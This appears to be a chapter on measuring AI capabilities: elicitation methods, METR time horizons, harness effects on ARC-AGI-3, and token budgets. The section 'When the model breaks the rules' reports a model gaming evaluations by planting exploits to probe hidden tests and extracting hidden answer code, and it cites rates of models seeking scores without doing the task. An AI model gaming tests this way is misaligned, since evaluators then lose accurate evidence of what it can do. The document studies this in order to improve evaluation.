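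While developers still hold the only copy of a model's weights, they can test what someone else with the weights could do, and publish that result beside the one for the product with safeguards. If they plan to release the weights, they need the result before the release, because it can't change the decision afterwards.

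## Deciding which methods and which successes count

A prompt that contains the answer makes a capability claim trivial, but it is hard to say how much help is too much. Someone who wants a model to repair a login page could paste in the finished repair, describe it in a sentence, show the model how somebody repaired a similar page, or just advise it to watch for empty passwords. All four prompts take little effort to write and require only chat access, so limits on budget and access don't distinguish between them. Training raises the same difficulty, since people with enough examples and computing power can train almost any skill into a model that lacked it.

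Anyone making a capability claim has to distinguish eliciting a skill the model already has from teaching it a new one. They also have to define what counts as success, because a model can pass a test without doing the task.

### The Codex definition

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced the program-writing model Codex, defines capability in order to describe cases where a model writes worse code than it could. It counts a model as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by prompting it, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its pretraining used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that draws out latent capabilities without adding new ones. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do a second task that requires the first. For instance, a model that can add three-digit numbers can presumably add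 single digits.

The catch-all about other techniques is circular because it relies on the distinction the definition is supposed to draw. "Much less data" also doesn't specify an amount, and there is no agreed test for when fine-tuning is small enough to reveal a skill rather than teach it. A thousand worked examples are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining, but they could be enough to teach a model one narrow skill.

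The condition about required tasks is hard to check, because a tester who sees only a model's outputs can't tell which steps the model took. The model might add three-digit numbers in larger chunks and never add two single digits separately. Even if the condition is close enough to right, because a little more thought or training would probably give the model single-digit addition, it adds nothing, since prompting or light fine-tuning would reveal that skill anyway.

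The condition does add something if a model can use knowledge in its plans that no prompt or modest fine-tuning gets it to state, much as people act on things they can't put into words. Showing that a model does this would require studying its internals. The possibility matters to someone worried about what the model might do unprompted, but much less to someone asking what a criminal could get from it.

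### Four ways to draw the line

One way to decide whether a success counts is to measure how much information the help contains. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on arithmetic problems. A sentence that short can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so most of the skill must have come from the model.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues applied this idea to fine-tuning. They trained a small number of randomly chosen weights and compared the results with the original pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. For a model that scored 30% before full fine-tuning and 80% after it, this would mean scores of up to 55% and about 77.5%. An S-shaped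 curve fitted the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

If each parameter takes 16 bits, changing 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text, which leaves very little room to teach a skill. Changing 10,000 parameters can store as much as 20,000 characters, or several pages, which could hold a useful manual. Results from changing the fewest parameters are therefore better evidence that the model already had the skill.

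Storage space is only an upper bound on how much information training adds. *Bits That Count* proposes a more direct measure, excess description length, the number of bits of generalisable information a model absorbs in training. In its experiments, when a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

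Any such measure has a weakness, because a few bits can be the hard part. The ten-digit combination of Maisy's safe is only 33 bits. In a program with a million lines, 20 bits are enough to identify the faulty line, though finding it may be most of the work. Counting only generalisable information deals with the line number, which is useless for the next program, but a trick that works everywhere can also fit in one sentence and have taken years of research to find.

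A swap test gives the same help to a weaker model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model repairs 40% of login pages unaided and a weak one repairs 5%. With the finished repair in the prompt, they repair 99% and 98%, so the repairs are coming from the prompt. With a worked example from a similar page, they repair 80% and 8%, so the example evidently helped the strong model use something the weak one lacked.

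The weaker model must be able to read the prompt and operate the tools, or it will fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. If it has the same hidden skill, both models will improve, and the tester may wrongly attribute the improvement to the help. When a result needs both a good model and good help, the test also can't show how much each contributed.

A third approach allows methods that cost less than a fixed percentage of the model's original training. This is easy to check if the developer publishes its costs, but the same percentage allows very different amounts of effort for different models. One percent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is $56,000. One percent of a billion-dollar run is $10 million, the entire budget of RAND's OC4 actor. The rule would permit more teaching as training became more expensive, even if the skill stayed just as easy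 to teach.

The remaining option is to drop the distinction between eliciting a skill and adding one, and count any method the reference actor would use. If a criminal would fine-tune the model on a stolen manual, that counts. To keep the claim from becoming trivial, testers also have to measure how well the same actor does without the model and subtract that result, much as cryptographers subtract the success rate of guessing.

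| Where the line falls | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of information supplied | Finding out whether training taught a skill or unlocked it | A very short hint can be the hard part |
| Swap test with a weaker model | Checking whether a prompt, tool or dataset does the work | Depends on the choice of weaker model |
| Share of the original training cost | Deciding when an altered model needs a claim of its own | Allows more teaching as training costs rise |
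| Whatever the reference actor would do | Claims about misuse | Needs a measurement of the actor without the model |

For misuse, the last rule is the best one, because an attack does the same harm wherever the skill came from. The information measure can still serve as a warning. If a few bits are enough to unlock a dangerous skill, someone may well find them by chance, whereas a skill that takes a large dataset to teach is available only to people who can assemble the data.

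Drawing the line between kinds of method instead, for example by allowing prompts and forbidding fine-tuning, doesn't work. That rule would allow a prompt containing a whole textbook but forbid fine-tuning that changes only ten of the model's weights. The kinds also overlap. Redwood Research counts optimising a "soft prompt" as fine-tuning, although a soft prompt is a string of numbers that takes the place of words in the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

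### Human helpers and tools

A programmer repairing the login page with a model might only run the tests and discard bad repairs, or she might also tell the model which file to open or rewrite half of its code. Suppose that in an hour she can repair 70% of such pages alone and 90% with the model, while a novice can repair none alone and 45% with it. Saying that the model can repair 90% of login pages would credit it with her work. The model adds 20 percentage points for her and 45 for the novice. A claim about novices should use the novice's results, unless novices could hire her.

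The rule has to be stricter when the claim is that a model can replace a person, and any human help after the task has started should count as a failure, or at least as part of the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often coding agents completed its research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a claim based on the average would mislead anyone who needed serving code.

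Tools raise the same question about credit. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that much recent AI progress probably comes from code interpreters, automatic checking and harnesses, and less from larger models. A swap test, which gives the same tools to an older model, could help settle this. The answer makes no difference to most users, who get the tools and the model together. It matters to someone whose product lacks those tools, or to someone deciding whether better tools have made an old model more dangerous.

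A search tool is a harder case because the model may find a finished repair on a public forum and apply it. The site owner would have a working page, but the result would be poor evidence that the model can repair a flaw nobody has discussed online. Evaluators should therefore exclude published answers when they test a claim about new flaws, but can allow them when the claim is about what a customer gets.

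### How METR measures a time horizon

METR summarises a model's capability as a single length of time, called the 50% time horizon. METR records how long people with relevant skills take to do a set of software tasks, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people 12 hours, though the model itself may take much less time.

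In its simplest form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

METR's estimates have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model can't do to locate the point where it starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

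### When the model breaks the rules

The limits on admissible methods also apply to methods the model chooses itself. METR (2026) detected cheating in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

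How METR treated these runs changed the horizon enormously:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest of three figures for Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest was nearly seven working weeks. METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. Instead, it used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

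The three rules can give different scores for the same attempts. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in two attempts, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these scores measures what the tester wants to know, which is how the model would have done in those five runs without the loophole.

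Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success overstates the ability, unless the model would have solved all of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the runs where it didn't cheat. In METR's case, discarding them also removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

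An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a model that extracts the expected answer from a hidden file hasn't written the software. Someone assessing whether a model can break out of a restricted environment should count such an exploit as success, because it shows the skill they want to measure. A single score can't serve both purposes, so testers should at least report how often the model cheated and what it would score under each rule.

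Evaluators can also fix the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks that the prompts in its harness and the wording of a task may affect how often models cheat, so a clearer instruction may sometimes be enough. Finding an instruction that keeps the model within the rules is then part of elicitation, and the resources used to find it count toward the search budget.

The choice of rule for scoring cheating matters much more for some models than for others. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models seek a higher score without doing the assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios differ from METR's tasks, so these rates can't be used to correct a time horizon. But with a gap this large, the ranking of two models could depend on how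 testers treat cheating.

### How often the model must succeed

Even when the runs are honest, a claim that a model "can do" a task must specify a success rate. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on an older set of tasks in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes from the same results. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the length of the tasks the model "can do" to about a tenth.

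The formula can estimate horizons for stricter success requirements. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, which makes b about 0.58. The same curve would then put the 95% horizon just under 2 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. Neither figure is reliable, because both depend entirely on the shape of the curve in a region where a few faulty tasks could change the result.

There is also direct evidence against assuming, for short tasks, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold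 increases. For the same reason, a small change in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way if that horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes.

Marcus objects that requiring a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and that there is no data for 95% or 99%. He is right about users who can't or don't check the model's work. Even 95% would be too low for an accountant who files the model's tax returns without reading them, but 50% can be enough for a hacker who can test each exploit. The required rate should depend on how much a failure would harm the reference actor and whether the actor can recognise it.

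A model's time horizon depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the required success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates from company data that models reach 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from a general index of AI capability are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

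Part of that gap comes from which people the AI is compared with. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the extrapolated horizons would still be three to four times too long. The messiness of real work plausibly explains the rest, though errors in the extrapolation could also contribute. The claim that a model "succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without a description of the tasks and of the people who would take four hours to do them.

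Human failures also need a rule. METR usually bases a task's length on the average time of the people who completed it, which leaves out those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A 10-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours with no change in what the model did. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single model's horizon.

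Automatic tests can't decide success in work that depends on judgement. METR began to cover more of this work in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

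A model might pass such a task with a design that looks good only to a hurried judge, though it can't pass by extracting the answer from a hidden file. The success rule therefore has to specify who the judges are, how long they spend on each answer and what they count as useful.

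## Prompts, tools and harnesses

Once a claim specifies the actor, the access, the admissible methods and the rule for success, evaluators have to find the method that scores best. Most people start with methods that don't change the weights, because anyone with API access can use them and trying one takes hours or days, with no training run. These methods change the model's input or how the surrounding software uses its output.

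### What people can change around a model

An engineer fixing a broken login page can tell the model to check for empty passwords, or paste in a similar flaw with its repair. Worked examples like this greatly helped text-davinci-002 with arithmetic, but the long instructions that today's coding harnesses add seem to matter much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on repairs to real software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The two harnesses' success rates, averaged over four models and more than 400 tasks, differed by 0.2 percentage points.

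Tools matter most when the model would otherwise lack information, such as the contents of the login file or the results of the tests. Once it can get both, more tools may add little. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A tool can also raise the score by supplying the answer. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

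The harness also determines what stays in the context window during a long job. Mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and stops when the window is full, which ended 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Claude Code and a third harness, OpenCode, summarise the history when it grows too long (called compaction), and they lost at most one attempt in this way. But most of the 11 attempts were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed, so running out of context was often a result of being stuck.

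Finally, a control loop calls the model repeatedly and decides what to do with each result. One copy of the model might write a repair, another criticise it, and a third revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract puzzles, describes a common version called a refinement loop, in which software prompts the model for a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback on it and prompts for a better one. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the competition, reported in 2025 that a loop built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model without such a loop, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The results come from different models, so the loop doesn't necessarily account for the whole difference.

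### Lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much one of these choices can matter. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by acting.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model on how few actions it takes to complete each level of a game. The score for a level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking does not lower the score, but a model that presses every button until something works can finish a game and still score almost zero.

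In the original official test, every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. At the launch in March 2026, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including moves from which Sol had learned how the game worked.

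OpenAI reran Sol on the 25 public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that still has its plan doesn't need to derive it again. But OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

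The 38.3% is also not an official score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but official scores come from a separate set of semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. It's unclear which set is harder, because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy.

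### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize soon provided better evidence by testing one model with two harnesses on the semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results, from September 2026. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

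| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

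The best run on the Provider Adapter scored higher than the best run on the Standard harness and cost 28% less. Even the most expensive Provider Adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard one. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester with only the Standard harness could have spent far more money on every other setting without getting near 99.9%.

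More reasoning effort didn't always raise scores on the Standard harness, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of that thinking in private, and the harness discards it. The table isn't enough to confirm this, and chance may account for part of the gap because ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

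The effort setting isn't a reliable guide to cost either. The maximum setting was the cheapest on both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks longer before each action wastes fewer actions, and every action requires another paid request. A claim about Astra should therefore give its running budget in dollars or tokens as well as the effort setting. Each of the 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 ARC Prize's testing policy now allows per run, so they don't directly show what Astra would score within that limit.

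The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage of the launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, which lacks the Provider Adapter's memory features, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize observed that Astra kept unusually dense notes, using an algebraic shorthand it had made up to record objects, rules and plans.

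### A shared interface or the developer's settings

ARC Prize wants to measure how models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for. Its human participants received no briefing or tools, and it thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the problems under similar conditions. Because every model uses the same minimal interface, differences in scores also can't come from one company having written better software around its model.

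The paper supports this position with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses measure their designers' preparation and don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three the researchers were targeting, so the harness did carry over to one new game. The example also shows that a model can score 0% without a harness on a game it can almost completely solve with one.

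OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone always has to choose the settings. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests a model under conditions most of its users never face. Using the same interface for every model may also not be neutral, since it hurts a model that relies on private reasoning more than it hurts one that writes everything down.

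François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder, he would still exclude harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general API settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he found acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

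The Standard harness uses the same method for every model, which is useful for comparing how much models can do with little support. The Provider Adapter allows the method to vary with the model, so its results come closer to the maximum in the definition of capability. If the reference actor is an API customer, who can switch on the same features, the Provider Adapter result is the relevant one. It would be dangerous to conclude from the Standard result that such a customer *cannot* do something.

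Neither harness includes everything a customer could build. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

Better control loops can also make a large difference. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which a model saves facts and small programs, hands subtasks to other copies of itself, and periodically rereads its history to revise its own instructions. On the public games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 20.54% for $774 in this harness, against 8.25% for $5,674 in a general harness called Hermes. It completed fewer levels than in Hermes, 64 against 70, but averaged 1.48 times the human number of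 actions on completed levels, against 15.3 times in Hermes. Hermes would have come out ahead if only the number of completed levels counted. Karten and his co-workers ran this comparison on their own harness, with one run per game, and the two harnesses had different stopping rules.

### Earlier estimates of the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put a general figure on such gains when harnesses were much cruder. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for five kinds of improvement: prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. They expressed each gain as the multiple of training compute that would have improved the score by the same amount. If a harness raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times as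 much training compute, the harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Matching most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would take more than 5 times the training compute, and matching some would take more than 20 times. Developing the improvements was cheap by comparison, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures made it plausible that people with modest means could greatly improve a model they hadn't trained. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each figure applies to a particular method on particular tasks. Multiplying the gain from a prompt by the gain from a tool would overstate their combined effect if both fix the same weakness.

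METR found a smaller effect in early 2024, when it tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. In a basic harness, the version straight from pretraining succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded 30%. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing and reading images, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular public harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

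METR had tried only some of the obvious methods and had spent just a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version. Its result is still easy to reconcile with the much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, because METR's basic harness already gave GPT-4 what most of the tasks required, while ARC Prize's harness deleted reasoning that Sol needed in a long game. The largest gains are likely to come from finding what the model isn't getting from its harness, so testers should read failed attempts, as OpenAI's staff did, before using their search budget on more elaborate software.

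### Whether a good harness for one model suits another

Several teams compared harnesses across models in 2026, and they mostly found that no harness was best for every model. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded for the three leading models:

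| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.4 |

Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but lost by 7.6 in Claude Code. With each model in its best harness, they tie at 65.3%. Fable did better in Hermes than in Claude Code, and Astra did slightly better in Pi than in Codex, so neither model did best in its own company's harness. But *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored within a point of 78.5% in all four harnesses.

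The same pairing of model and harness can do well on one set of tasks and badly on another. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a large set of software repairs, probably because OpenCode did not continue a reply that had reached the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to go on. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, and OpenCode was the best, with a mean score of 65.1 against 25.9 for the worst, Goose. For the other nine models it tested, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 5.0 to 9.5 points.

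Many smaller differences may be noise. Liu and Han tested this by rerunning the same model in the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. They calculate that even 445 tasks are only enough to reliably detect differences of about 5 points or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart on 100 tasks, so some of those reversals could have happened in a rerun.

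How much more the model matters than the harness depends largely on which models are compared. In ShellBench, the model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness 0.36%, but the 12 models ranged from very weak to very strong. Among the five best, the shares were 65.6% and 16.5%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which combined many benchmarks, also found that the range of effects was 5.2 times as large for models as for harnesses. Such comparisons help a buyer choosing among all models, but not a tester who has one model and wants its best score.

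The rule for what counts as success can also change how harnesses rank. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files it relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about naming sources and avoiding outdated information from all the tasks, Codex rose from fourth place to first. OpenClaw, which several of these researchers maintain, had come first under the full rules by a hundredth of a point.

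Cost savings from a harness don't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. The extra spending on GLM-5.3-Flash produced no detectable improvement.

Part of the reason may be that developers train models to work with particular software. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as many as 29 points when moved to another. So a tester can start with a harness that worked on the last model, but has to compare it with others on the new model, using tasks that nobody used to tune it. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and scored it on another. Compared with using a single harness for all ten models, this raised the share of tasks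 completed in full by only about 2.5 to 2.7 points and hardly changed the average score.

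## Token budgets and repeated attempts

After choosing the harness, a tester still has to decide when to stop a run and how many runs to allow. Both decisions are part of the running budget. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through repairing the login page scores zero, the same as a model that couldn't begin the repair.

### What larger budgets added

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI reported how much testers miss by stopping early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the main experiment, the researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results for ten models on one cybersecurity benchmark and five models on another.

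Every model used the same simple harness and made five runs at each task under each condition. A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the cyber tests. These totals can far exceed a context window because they count everything the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads its history at every step. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs of the main experiment, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the rest it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

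This table shows the average gain when the budget increases from what published evaluations usually allow to the largest tested, in percentage points (or HealthBench's own points). Figures after ± show the spread.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, all runs | Gain, no feedback | Gain, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
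| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

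The spreads in the first two rows are nearly as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor predictor of any one model's gain. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved. Some of the problems may also have been in newer models' training data.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. One likely reason is that a model can't test medical advice the way it can test a program by running it, so it gains little from using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also say that their harness may not have suited the task, or that the grading may have hidden an improvement.

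### Why one summary reports 25% and the paper about one point

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, respectively. These results are compatible because the paper measures gains from a larger starting budget, the top of the range that published evaluations allow (7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro). The models had already made most of their gains by that point.

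For TerminalBench, the summary's starting point is probably closer to normal practice. The benchmark's published time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. The median limit is 15 minutes, so a typical run stops much earlier.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase, such as a rise from 50% to 62.5%. AISI doesn't specify, but it gives a comparable figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the budget for Humanity's Last Exam went up to 5 million tokens. The 22% is very unlikely to mean percentage points, because the paper found a gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark over a much wider range of budgets. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated the 25% without explaining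 either point.

### Long tasks and newer models

The cyber results show larger gains at high budgets. One benchmark consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

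People with little money can afford such budgets. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run for an earlier evaluation on The Last Ones that allowed up to 100 million tokens. At that price, the amateur in RAND's lowest category, who has $1,000, could pay for 12 runs.

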